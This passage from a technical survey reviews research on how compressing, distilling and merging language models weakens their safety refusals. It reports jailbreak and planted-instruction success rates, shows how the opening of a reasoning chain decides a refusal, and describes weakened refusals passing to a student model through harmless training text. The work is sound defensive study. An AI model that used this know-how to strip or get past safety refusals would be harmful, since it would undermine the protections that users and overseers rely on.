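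### Experts deleted for good and shortened caches

SafeStart saves time but not memory, because every expert must stay loaded for the next prompt. An operator who needs a smaller file has to delete experts permanently, and those experts are then unavailable for the opening of a reply. The software scores experts on a sample of text, much as Wanda scores weights, so the choice of sample matters here too.

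Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues studied this kind of compression in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression with Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026). Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that such compression reduces safety. They also tried permanent removal with a method called REAP, scoring experts on a sample of 512 ordinary conversations and disabling the lowest-scoring 25% in every layer. Qwen1.5-MoE lost 30.0 points on mathematics problems and OLMoE lost 51.9, far more than REAP's developers report for larger models with samples suited to the task. Baghaei Potraghloo's team concluded that they couldn't trust their setup and left REAP out of the safety comparison.

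An operator can also save memory by compressing the key–value cache of intermediate results. The software can store the entries with fewer bits, as Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou did, or drop some of them. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Ma, Gao and colleagues as further evidence that cache compression can remove refusals with little loss of accuracy. They also cite Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that different ways of detecting refusals give conflicting results once the cache is compressed. Ni and Lao (2026) propose AnchorKV, a method that protects refusals when the software drops cache entries.

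## Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known recent case of distillation comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its 671 billion weights are far too many for most users' hardware, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that reason in the same style.

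### How DeepSeek made the small models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek first rewarded the model for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, then trained it on selected outputs and ordinary text. In the last stage it added rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model may learn to exploit the rewards instead of improving. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, provided the safety reward, which covered both the chain of thought and the answer.

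DeepSeek made the small models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of the large model's outputs. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that these models were not trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and that DeepSeek documents no safety training for them.

If two papers are right, the small models copied a version of R1 that had not yet been trained to be safe. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek distilled them with its supervised training dataset. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, that dataset has about 800,000 samples and was used before the training stage with safety rewards.

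A small R1 model could inherit refusals from R1 or keep those of the Llama or Qwen model it was built from. The finished R1 was itself only moderately safe. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rate its safety as comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and higher when R1 runs alongside a separate risk control system that is not part of the weights.

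The sources disagree about which models the six small ones were built from, so it is harder to tell whether they kept their earlier refusals. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists a chat model as the starting point for each of the six. Yamaguchi and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for two of them, which are the names of base models without safety training. If that is correct, those two had no trained refusals to lose. The 70-billion-parameter model is the clearest case, because it was built from Llama 3.3 70B, a safety-trained chat model.

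### Two evaluations from 2025

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared that model with Llama 3.3 70B and R1. They sent all three the same prompts and had GPT-4o judge most of the replies. The table gives the share of safe outcomes, which in the last two rows means the share of attacks that failed.

| Test (number of prompts) | Llama 3.3 70B | Small R1 model, 70B | R1 |
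|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code (500) | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks (810) | 17.9% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
| Instructions planted in the input (251) | 74.9% | 61.0% | 59.8% |

The small model was less safe than its starting model, Llama 3.3, in five of the six tests. Zhou's team concludes that distillation reduced safety "consistently in all the safety tests", but the small model resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 3.3. It still failed the jailbreak test three times out of four. On jailbreaks and planted instructions it scored within about a point of R1, which suggests that it picked up some of R1's behaviour as well as its reasoning style. On the misuse of code it was less safe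 than both Llama 3.3 and R1.

When both models answered a harmful question, two automatic scorers rated the small model's answer as more helpful. The small model's chains of thought were also less safe than its final answers. On the first test in the table, 40.4% of its chains of thought were safe, compared with 46.0% of its answers. In one example from the R1 models, the chain of thought went through ways to break into the United Nations' network before the model refused in its final answer. An operator who checks only final answers would miss such unsafe reasoning.

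The second evaluation covers all six small models in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and their colleagues at the telecom company China Unicom used CHiSafetyBench, which has two parts. In the first, a model answers multiple-choice questions about which content is risky. In the second, it replies to risky questions, and the testers count how often it refuses and how often its reply is harmful. The researchers compared each small model with the chat model they took to be its starting point.

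| Model | Recognises risky content, before → after | Refuses risky questions, before → after | Harmful replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
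| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Average | 76.2% → 74.0% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 5.6% → 3.1% |

On average, recognition of risky content fell by 2.17 percentage points and harmful replies fell by 2.45 points. More than half of the drop in harmful replies came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had been by far the worst. The two models that had given no harmful replies began to give some. Discrimination was the weakest area, with recognition falling in all six models, by up to 25 points in Qwen 7B.

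### Why the evaluations disagree

Both teams tested the 70-billion-parameter model, so the choice of models can't fully explain why their results differ. After distillation, this model became less safe on most of the English tests, but in Chinese it refused risky questions slightly more often and gave half as many harmful replies.

One likely reason, suggested by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, is that the Llama models had seen little Chinese, and the Chinese text among the 800,000 examples helped them understand the questions. This explanation fits the gains of the 8-billion-weight Llama, but the team did not test it, for example by asking the same questions in English.

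The two teams also measured different things. The biggest loss in English was in the misuse of a tool that runs code, which CHiSafetyBench doesn't test. A model can also refuse less often without doing more harm if it discusses risky questions carefully. On questions about discrimination, the 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 25.9% to 19.8% after distillation, but its harmful replies also fell slightly. The five smaller models may have been compared with another model trained from the same base instead of with their true starting model. If so, the comparison measures the difference between two ways of training that base.

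### Where the small models decide to refuse

Yamaguchi and colleagues later studied how two of the small models, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, arrive at a refusal. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, they had the model write five chains of thought, and five answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain mostly agreed, while different chains for the same prompt could lead to opposite outcomes. The decision to refuse therefore forms at least partly during the reasoning.

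They then took 32 prompts on which the outcome depended on the chain of thought and regenerated the rest of the reply from successive points in the chain. In Llama 8B, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. On a prompt asking for help with identity theft, when they made the model begin with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it complied almost every time, with an average score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00 over 15 attempts.

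The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in Qwen 7B, which comes from a different model family but learned from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues think both students may have picked up the link between opening and outcome from R1. This is the best evidence that something about refusal passed from R1 to the small models, though it may be a habit of wording more than a judgment about harm. An opening like "I'm trying to figure out" treats the request as the model's own problem to solve, as one would start a mathematics exercise, and the training examples included plenty of those. The link to mathematics exercises is a guess. The researchers also chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, so the opening may matter less when a request is plainly harmful.

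### Distillation on harmless examples

The R1 evaluations compare finished products that differ in many ways at once, whereas controlled experiments from 2026 isolate single causes. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small chat models that already refused most plainly harmful requests. They trained each one on about 15,000 ordinary, harmless instructions, with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. Half of the training signal came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

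They also varied the prompt template, the special markers that chat software adds to show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. They trained each student once with these markers and once on the same text without them, then tested every student with the markers. For comparison, they trained the students on the same examples with no teacher. The table shows the share of harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, that succeeded.

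| Student and test | Before | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers | Trained with markers, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
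| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Distillation with markers weakened refusal in every row, and without markers the loss was smaller or absent. In four of the six rows, training without a teacher weakened refusal about as much as distillation did, so much of the loss seems to come from training a chat model further on harmless chats, regardless of who wrote the answers. The teacher clearly added to the loss only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma.

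Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the model's learned refusals are tied to the markers, so training on thousands of helpful replies in the chat format overwrites the link. To find out whose format matters, they gave the markers to only the teacher or only the student. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate was 16.9% when only the teacher had them, 18.3% when only the student did and 51.4% when both did. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause. Their figures better fit the explanation that large safety losses appear only when teacher and student use the same format, with or without markers. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 11.4% when only the teacher had the markers and 13.4% when only the student did, close to the 12.2% before distillation. It was 29.8% when neither had them and 39.8% when both did. Perhaps a student learns less overall from a teacher that reads the text in a different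 format. The comparison doesn't include the usefulness scores that would settle this.

The refusal direction was again an unreliable warning of weakened safety. After distillation without markers, Llama's refusal direction was almost parallel to the original (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical), but the model's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench had more than doubled.

Distilling without markers and then deploying with them is a weaker remedy than the table suggests. It gives up at least about half of the improvement in usefulness, and it protects refusal mainly in the format with markers, which the training left alone. When SORRY-Bench requests were sent without markers, the Gemma student distilled without them complied with 41.0%, compared with 19.9% before distillation. Anyone running the weights on their own machine can leave the markers out. Mixing the two formats half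 and half kept nearly all of Gemma's gain in usefulness, but its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench still rose to 38.9%.

All of these students used LoRA adapters, and automatic judges scored them. The small R1 models instead had full training on 800,000 reasoning examples, which could do either more or less damage than LoRA training.

### Refusals that made the students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that distilling a safe model's refusals can make the student less safe. To improve refusals outside English, they collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on those replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as judge.

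| Student | Jailbreaks that succeeded before | After distillation | After distillation on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher failed on only 3.1% of the prompts. The rise for Llama could be chance, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. In a check of 300 replies, human raters called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o, the judge, called 150 unsafe, so it was somewhat strict but not far off.

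The researchers attribute the loss of safety to the content of the teacher's replies. About a third were what they call boundary replies, which handle a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing, for example by discussing a controversial piece of history or steering through a risky role-play. A capable teacher can do this safely, but a small student may learn from the same examples to engage with such requests at length without learning where to stop. When the team removed the boundary replies and trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half.

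This result is the study's strongest evidence for their explanation. They also propose that distillation magnifies the teacher's few failures and that training on a narrow task erases older skills, but they did not test either idea separately. Some skills did decline. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, and cleaning the data did not restore it. They did not check whether a student trained only on simple refusals also refuses harmless requests, which is the most likely drawback of such data.

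### A teacher's weakness in harmless text

Removing harmful examples from the training data may not be enough if the teacher model is unsafe. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they call subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal behavior passes to the student this way.

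They used Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B as teachers, and weakened each one's refusal by subtracting a multiple of its refusal direction from its internal activity. The weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on those answers. A control student trained on the answers of the unaltered teacher to the same prompts. The researchers tested everyone on 100 harmful requests and calculated the share of the teacher's damage that reached the student:

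$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's rate}-\text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate}-\text{original teacher's rate}}$$

Here "rate" means the harmful compliance rate. A value of 0 means that nothing transferred from the teacher to the student, and 1 means that the student lost as much as the teacher.

| Strength of the weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
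|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the strongest setting, τ was 0.32 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5. Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, whereas Qwen2.5 students became less safe as soon as their teacher's refusals noticeably declined. An inspector reading the training data would have found only harmless questions and their answers.

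The figures are rough because each student was tested on only 100 requests, with a single judge. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's test replies were garbled. König and colleagues did not weaken the teachers in random directions, so they can't rule out that any comparable disturbance would have harmed the students. Because teacher and student were copies of the same model, the result is most relevant to a developer who distils from a damaged model of the same family. It probably doesn't explain the small R1 models, since Cloud's work suggests that the effect may not occur between models with different origins, and R1 shares no base model with Llama or Qwen.

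### Repairing a distilled model

Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained all six small models, and R1 itself, on about 50,000 examples. Some dealt with risky subjects such as discrimination, and others were chains of thought, included to protect the models' reasoning. On average, the six small models then did better than the chat models they had been compared with:

| Average of six models | Chat models | Small R1 models | After safety training |
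|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises risky content | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Refuses risky questions | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful replies | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Reasoning declined only slightly, with mathematics scores falling by at most 3.1 points and programming scores by at most 4.1. The paper's text reports an 18.39% rise in refusals across all seven models, but its table shows a rise of 8.39 points, from 60.54% to 68.93%.

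Ordinary safety training still worked after distillation, at least on this test. The team tested safety only in Chinese, and not on jailbreaks or misuse of tools, so the results are little evidence about the losses that Zhou and colleagues found. The team also did not count refusals of harmless questions, although a model trained on 50,000 examples, many of them on risky subjects, could easily become too cautious.

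Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, use distillation itself for the repair and limit it to the tokens that matter for safety. They first make a teacher out of the model they want to fix, by adding its refusal direction to its internal activity. This teacher refuses everything, harmless requests included. Comparing its probabilities with those of the unaltered model shows which tokens the refusal direction favours most, and the 50 that come up most often form a set S. The student then writes replies to harmful prompts, and at each step the training reduces

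$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{v\in S}p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where p_s and p_t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v. An ordinary version of this loss would add up all the tokens in the vocabulary and so pull the student towards a teacher that refuses everything. With only the 50 tokens in the sum, the method leaves the rest of the student's behaviour mostly alone, and it needs only 100 harmful prompts.

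On Qwen2.5 7B, the average success rate of harmful requests over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while the average score on five tests of general ability barely changed (68.90 to 69.17). The success rate fell much less on Llama models, from 5.26% to 4.06% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama 3 8B. Another method, MoCAN, reduced the rate on Llama 3.2 3B to 2.74%, but also lowered the model's general ability score by almost 6 points.

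All four models in these tests were ordinary chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Nobody has shown that the method can rebuild refusals that distillation has removed, and a small R1 model would be a harder case. Whether it refuses can depend on the first sentence of its reasoning, which may not contain typical refusal words such as "cannot". The method also needs a refusal direction strong enough to build the teacher from. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed that direction from four reasoning models, two of them small R1 models, harmful compliance rose less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal and reasoning seem harder to separate in such models, so a repair aimed at one is more likely to disturb the other.

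## Chat models merged by averaging their weights

Merging is only arithmetic on the weights of finished models, so it doesn't need a GPU. Each parent is a complete model, unlike the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model. If only one parent has learned to refuse, the merging formula determines how much of its safety training the merged weights keep, but the merged model's behaviour often isn't proportional to that share.

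### What an average keeps

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\lambda\,\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_B$$

With λ = 0.5 the parents count equally. The other common recipe starts from the base model the parents share. It treats whatever each parent learned on top of the base as a change, called a task vector, and adds the changes together:

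$$\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\tau_k$$

If the α values add up to 1, the two recipes give the same result.

Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the base model and safety training raises it by d = 0.06, to 0.46, in chat model A. Model B comes from the same base but was trained only to write code, and its weight is still 0.40. Averaging the two gives 0.43, which keeps half of d. If three of four parents had the safety change, an equal merge would keep three quarters of it. If B had instead been a coding version of A, both parents would contain d and the merge would keep all of it. Before merging, an operator should therefore find out whether each parent descends from the safety-trained chat model or only from its base.

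The second recipe can also keep all of d by adding A's change at full strength (α = 1), but it then adds B's change on top, which may interfere with A's. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting the safety change from a chat model can make it unsafe again.

### One unsafe parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. According to Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, the study found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, add that the misaligned parent can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while the merged model's task scores hardly change. They write that this happened with several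 popular methods, including plain averaging, and even when every parent was safe on its own. The claim about safe parents goes too far, since Hammoud's merges included a misaligned parent.

An operator who merges specialised models is quite likely to include an unsafe one. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained for a field such as medicine are often much less safe than general chat models. Roy and colleagues measured the effect of averaging such models on Llama 3 8B. The general chat model gave toxic replies 18.4% of the time, a version with extra safety training 6.1%, and two specialised models 25.8% and 24.1%. Plain averaging produced a model with a rate of 22.7%, close to the specialised ones. Its reasoning score was 78.4, against 79.1 and 80.3 for the specialised models, so an accuracy test would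 have given little reason to reject it.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy treats safety as one more skill that the merged model should have. They generate synthetic safety examples and use them to choose how much each parent counts. In Roy and colleagues' notation, the software looks for the α values that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}\Big(\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_k\alpha_k\tau_k\Big)+\lambda R(\alpha)$$

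where the first term is the merged model's error on the safety examples and R discourages large changes. This can only work as well as the examples cover the harms that matter. In this form it also has a single setting per parent. If a medical model has lost its refusals, the search can turn that model down, but its medical knowledge goes down with it.

### Refusals that survive and a safety skill that does not

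Choudhary and colleagues merged two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, each with a different safety skill. One learned from about 9,000 medical prompts to grade how harmful a request is on a scale from 0 to 3. The other learned from about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks.

They merged the two parent models with equal weighting in four ways. Linear merging averages the weights, and SLERP averages them along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES discards the smallest changes from the base model and keeps the larger change where the parents moved a weight in opposite directions. DARE-TIES also deletes some changes at random.

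| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B before training | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

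The linear merge kept nearly all the refusals but lost most of the ability to grade prompts by how dangerous they are. If averaging the weights had also averaged the parents' behaviour, the merge would have refused about 44% of jailbreaks and graded about 39% of prompts correctly. An operator who tested only refusals would miss the loss of grading and conclude that safety had survived.

This result doesn't contradict Hammoud's, because neither parent was clearly unsafe. The grading model refused almost nothing, but it probably wasn't helping the attackers. It had learned to reply with a grade, and the test counts any reply that isn't a refusal as compliance.

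Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the weight changes. In every layer, refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training had. The two sets of changes were almost perpendicular (a similarity of 0.011, where 1 means the same direction), so they did not cancel out. TIES and DARE-TIES favour large changes by design, and where the parent models had changed a weight in opposite directions, the merge kept the refusal model's direction 73.5% of the time.

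To test the explanation, they retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples and merged again. If the size of the weight change were the full explanation, grading should have recovered, but it stayed at 10.5% in the linear merge and 0.4% with TIES, while refusals in the linear merge fell to 58.8%. DARE-TIES did reverse, with 20.0% grading and 29.2% refusals, but that result would not serve an operator who wanted both. The researchers still read the experiment as support for their account, but they concede that the retrained parent was also a weaker refuser on its own (77.0%) and that the direct test would be to scale the two changes to equal size before merging. A simpler possibility is that half of the grading change is too weak to produce grades, whatever the other parent contributes. Merging the grading model with the original Gemma would test this, but they did not try it.

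The researchers also looked for the damage inside the models by finding which attention heads (the separate units that move information between tokens) each model needs for its task. Every merged model kept between 49% and 65% of the heads that grading depends on, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Checking which parts of a network remain in use therefore doesn't show whether the skill still works. These results come from one very small model and one pair of skills, always merged with equal weighting.

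### Merging a chat model back towards its base

Some developers merge a chat model with its base model. Chat training makes models overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that blending in the base weights reduces this overconfidence. They measured it by calibration error, the typical gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right. On a hard knowledge test, Gemma 3 12B had a calibration error of 0.02 as a base model and 0.53 as a chat model. A blend with 40% chat weights had an error of 0.22 and answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, more than the base model (42.4%) or the chat model (39.8%).

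Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on blends of every proportion. ToxiGen tests for hateful text, and a higher score is safer. WMDP, which the unlearning studies also used, tests for hazardous knowledge, and a lower score is safer.

| Share of chat weights | Gemma 3 12B: ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
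| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge changed little, as one would expect if chat training had never removed it. Protection against toxic text fell quickly. A blend that kept 90% of Gemma's chat training lost about two thirds of what that training had added on ToxiGen, and the same blend of Qwen scored below the base model. In Choudhary's merges, by contrast, half of the refusal training was enough to keep nearly all the refusals.

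The 90% blend of Gemma would also pass an ordinary quality check. It followed 76.2% of explicit instructions, compared with 77.1% for the chat model, and scored higher on the knowledge test. Hu and colleagues suggest 50% as a simple default. At that setting, Gemma has none of the chat model's advantage on ToxiGen, but it also follows only 47.5% of instructions, a drop an operator would notice.

Neither test measures refusal. WMDP tests whether a model can correctly answer a question about a pathogen, and a chat model that can do so may still refuse to explain the answer to someone who wants to cause harm. It is reasonable to expect refusals to weaken in these blends, but the study includes no figures on this.

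### Whether a public base model makes the merge harmless

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor". They argue that blending the base and chat models adds no new risk to the community, because anyone can already download the base model, and that any such blend is at least as safe as the base model alone.

The paper's table doesn't quite support the second claim. All nine Qwen blends scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and most blends of either family scored slightly above both parents on WMDP. These differences are small and may be noise. Safety tests also can't measure how useful a model is to someone with bad intentions. The 50% Gemma blend solved 43.0% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the base model solved 16.3%. A model that is as unsafe as the base but much more capable could do more harm.

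The first claim is stronger when the worry is a determined attacker. Such an attacker can download the base model and make the same blend, or remove the chat model's refusals for a few dollars, as Arditi and colleagues did, so publishing one more weakened version gives them little. This holds only if the base and chat weights are already public, so it doesn't apply to a company that blends its own unreleased models and publishes the result.

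An operator replacing the chat model with a blend should compare the blend with the chat model, not the public base model. Suppose a company runs a customer service assistant on the chat model and switches to the 90% blend because its answers are better calibrated. Its customers move from a system that scored 86.4 on ToxiGen to one that scores 58.2. The base model is worse, but they never used it. The same comparison applies to anyone who relied on the chat model's refusals instead of a separate filter. Hu and colleagues warn that the blend may weaken refusals and that anyone who deploys one should first test its safety thoroughly.

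### Merging to repair a fine-tuned model

Merging can also make a model safer. Fine-tuning, further training on a narrow task, often weakens refusals even when the training examples are harmless, and blending in weights from a safer model can restore them. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors* introduces MergeAlign, which interpolates between the weight changes that made one model an expert and those that made a general model safe. The paper reports large safety gains with little or no loss of expertise on Llama 3 models for medicine and finance. According to Song and Zheng, all such methods face a trade-off, because strong correction often harms fluency and task performance, while weak correction may leave the model unsafe.

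SafeMERGE tries to avoid this by correcting only some layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with a chat model that has learned a task through a LoRA adapter. They train a second adapter on up to 2,500 public safety examples, once, and can reuse it for any task. Then, for each layer i, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's:

$$V^i=W^i_{\text{chat}}-W^i_{\text{base}},\qquad C^i=\frac{V^iV^{i\top}}{\lVert V^i\rVert_F}$$

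V shows what chat training did to the layer, and multiplying by C emphasises the parts of any other change that lie in the same directions. Let ΔW_f be the change from the task adapter. SafeMERGE compares it with its projection:

$$\rho^i=\cos\big(\Delta W_f^i,\;C^i\Delta W_f^i\big)$$

If ρ is high, the task training stayed close to the directions of chat training, and SafeMERGE leaves the layer unchanged. If ρ falls below a threshold τ, SafeMERGE replaces the layer's change, ΔW_f, with the weighted average αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s, where ΔW_s is the safety adapter's change. A higher τ corrects more layers, which makes the model safer but worse at its task. The best values of τ were between 0.6 and 0.8.

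The table shows the effect on task accuracy and on the share of harmful requests the models answered in one test, DirectHarm. The first four rows are models trained on school mathematics, and the last is a model trained on medical questions.

| Model | Harmful replies: chat model | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Task accuracy: chat model | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
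| Llama-2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 22.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 73.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 58.4% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 54.6% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, medical | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.1% | 55.2% | 72.6% | 72.2% |

SafeMERGE kept almost all the gains from fine-tuning and removed most of the damage to safety. Three of the models ended up safer than the chat models they came from, presumably because the safety adapter trained them to refuse more. Llama-2 did not fully regain its original safety. RESTA, a rival method that subtracts an unsafe model's change from the whole network, reduced the medical Llama-2's harmful replies to 5.8%, but accuracy fell to 57.1%, barely above the chat model before fine-tuning. Blending the whole network with the chat model matched SafeMERGE's 8.1% harmful replies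 but answered only 64.5% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for SafeMERGE. Choosing which layers to merge therefore mainly improved accuracy.

When Djuhera and colleagues picked layers by the size of their change instead of its direction, Llama 3.1's mathematics score fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and the model still answered 17.4% of harmful requests. A layer may have changed a lot simply because the model needed that change to learn the task.

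SafeMERGE's reference direction captures more than safety, because the difference between a chat model and its base includes everything that chat training taught, such as following instructions and writing in a certain format. A layer can therefore fail the check for reasons unrelated to safety. The main results don't cover jailbreaks or refusals of harmless requests, and a safety adapter that makes a model stricter than the original could well make it refuse more harmless requests.

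### Protecting directions instead of layers

Roy and colleagues' method, AlignMerge, works on directions across the whole network. It starts from a chat model and looks for the change δ that best combines several parents, using the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output responds when weights move in a given direction. The search minimises three terms:

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\lVert\delta-\Delta\theta_k\rVert_G^2+\lambda_{\text{align}}\lVert P_A\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2+\lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max(0,\,A_{\min}-A(\theta+\delta))\big]^2$$

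The left term keeps the merged model close to the parent models, whose own changes are Δθ_k. Without the other two terms, the best δ is the weighted average of those changes, so the method reduces to ordinary merging.

The middle term penalises changes in the directions that matter most for safety. The researchers find these directions by running safety prompts through the chat model and identifying where its responses are most sensitive. P_A then picks out the part of δ that lies along them. In their two-weight example, the safety-sensitive weight has a penalty factor of 4 and the other weight a factor of 0, so moving the sensitive weight by 0.1 adds 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 to the total, while moving the other by the same amount adds nothing. The merge can therefore draw on the specialised parents mostly through weights that matter little for safety.

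The last term penalizes a merge if its alignment score A falls below a minimum. A measures how cleanly the model's internal activity separates safe from unsafe prompts. If the chat model scores 0.90 and the operator requires 95% of that, the minimum is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 gets no penalty, and one that scores 0.84 gets a penalty of 0.015², or 0.000225, multiplied by λ_bud.

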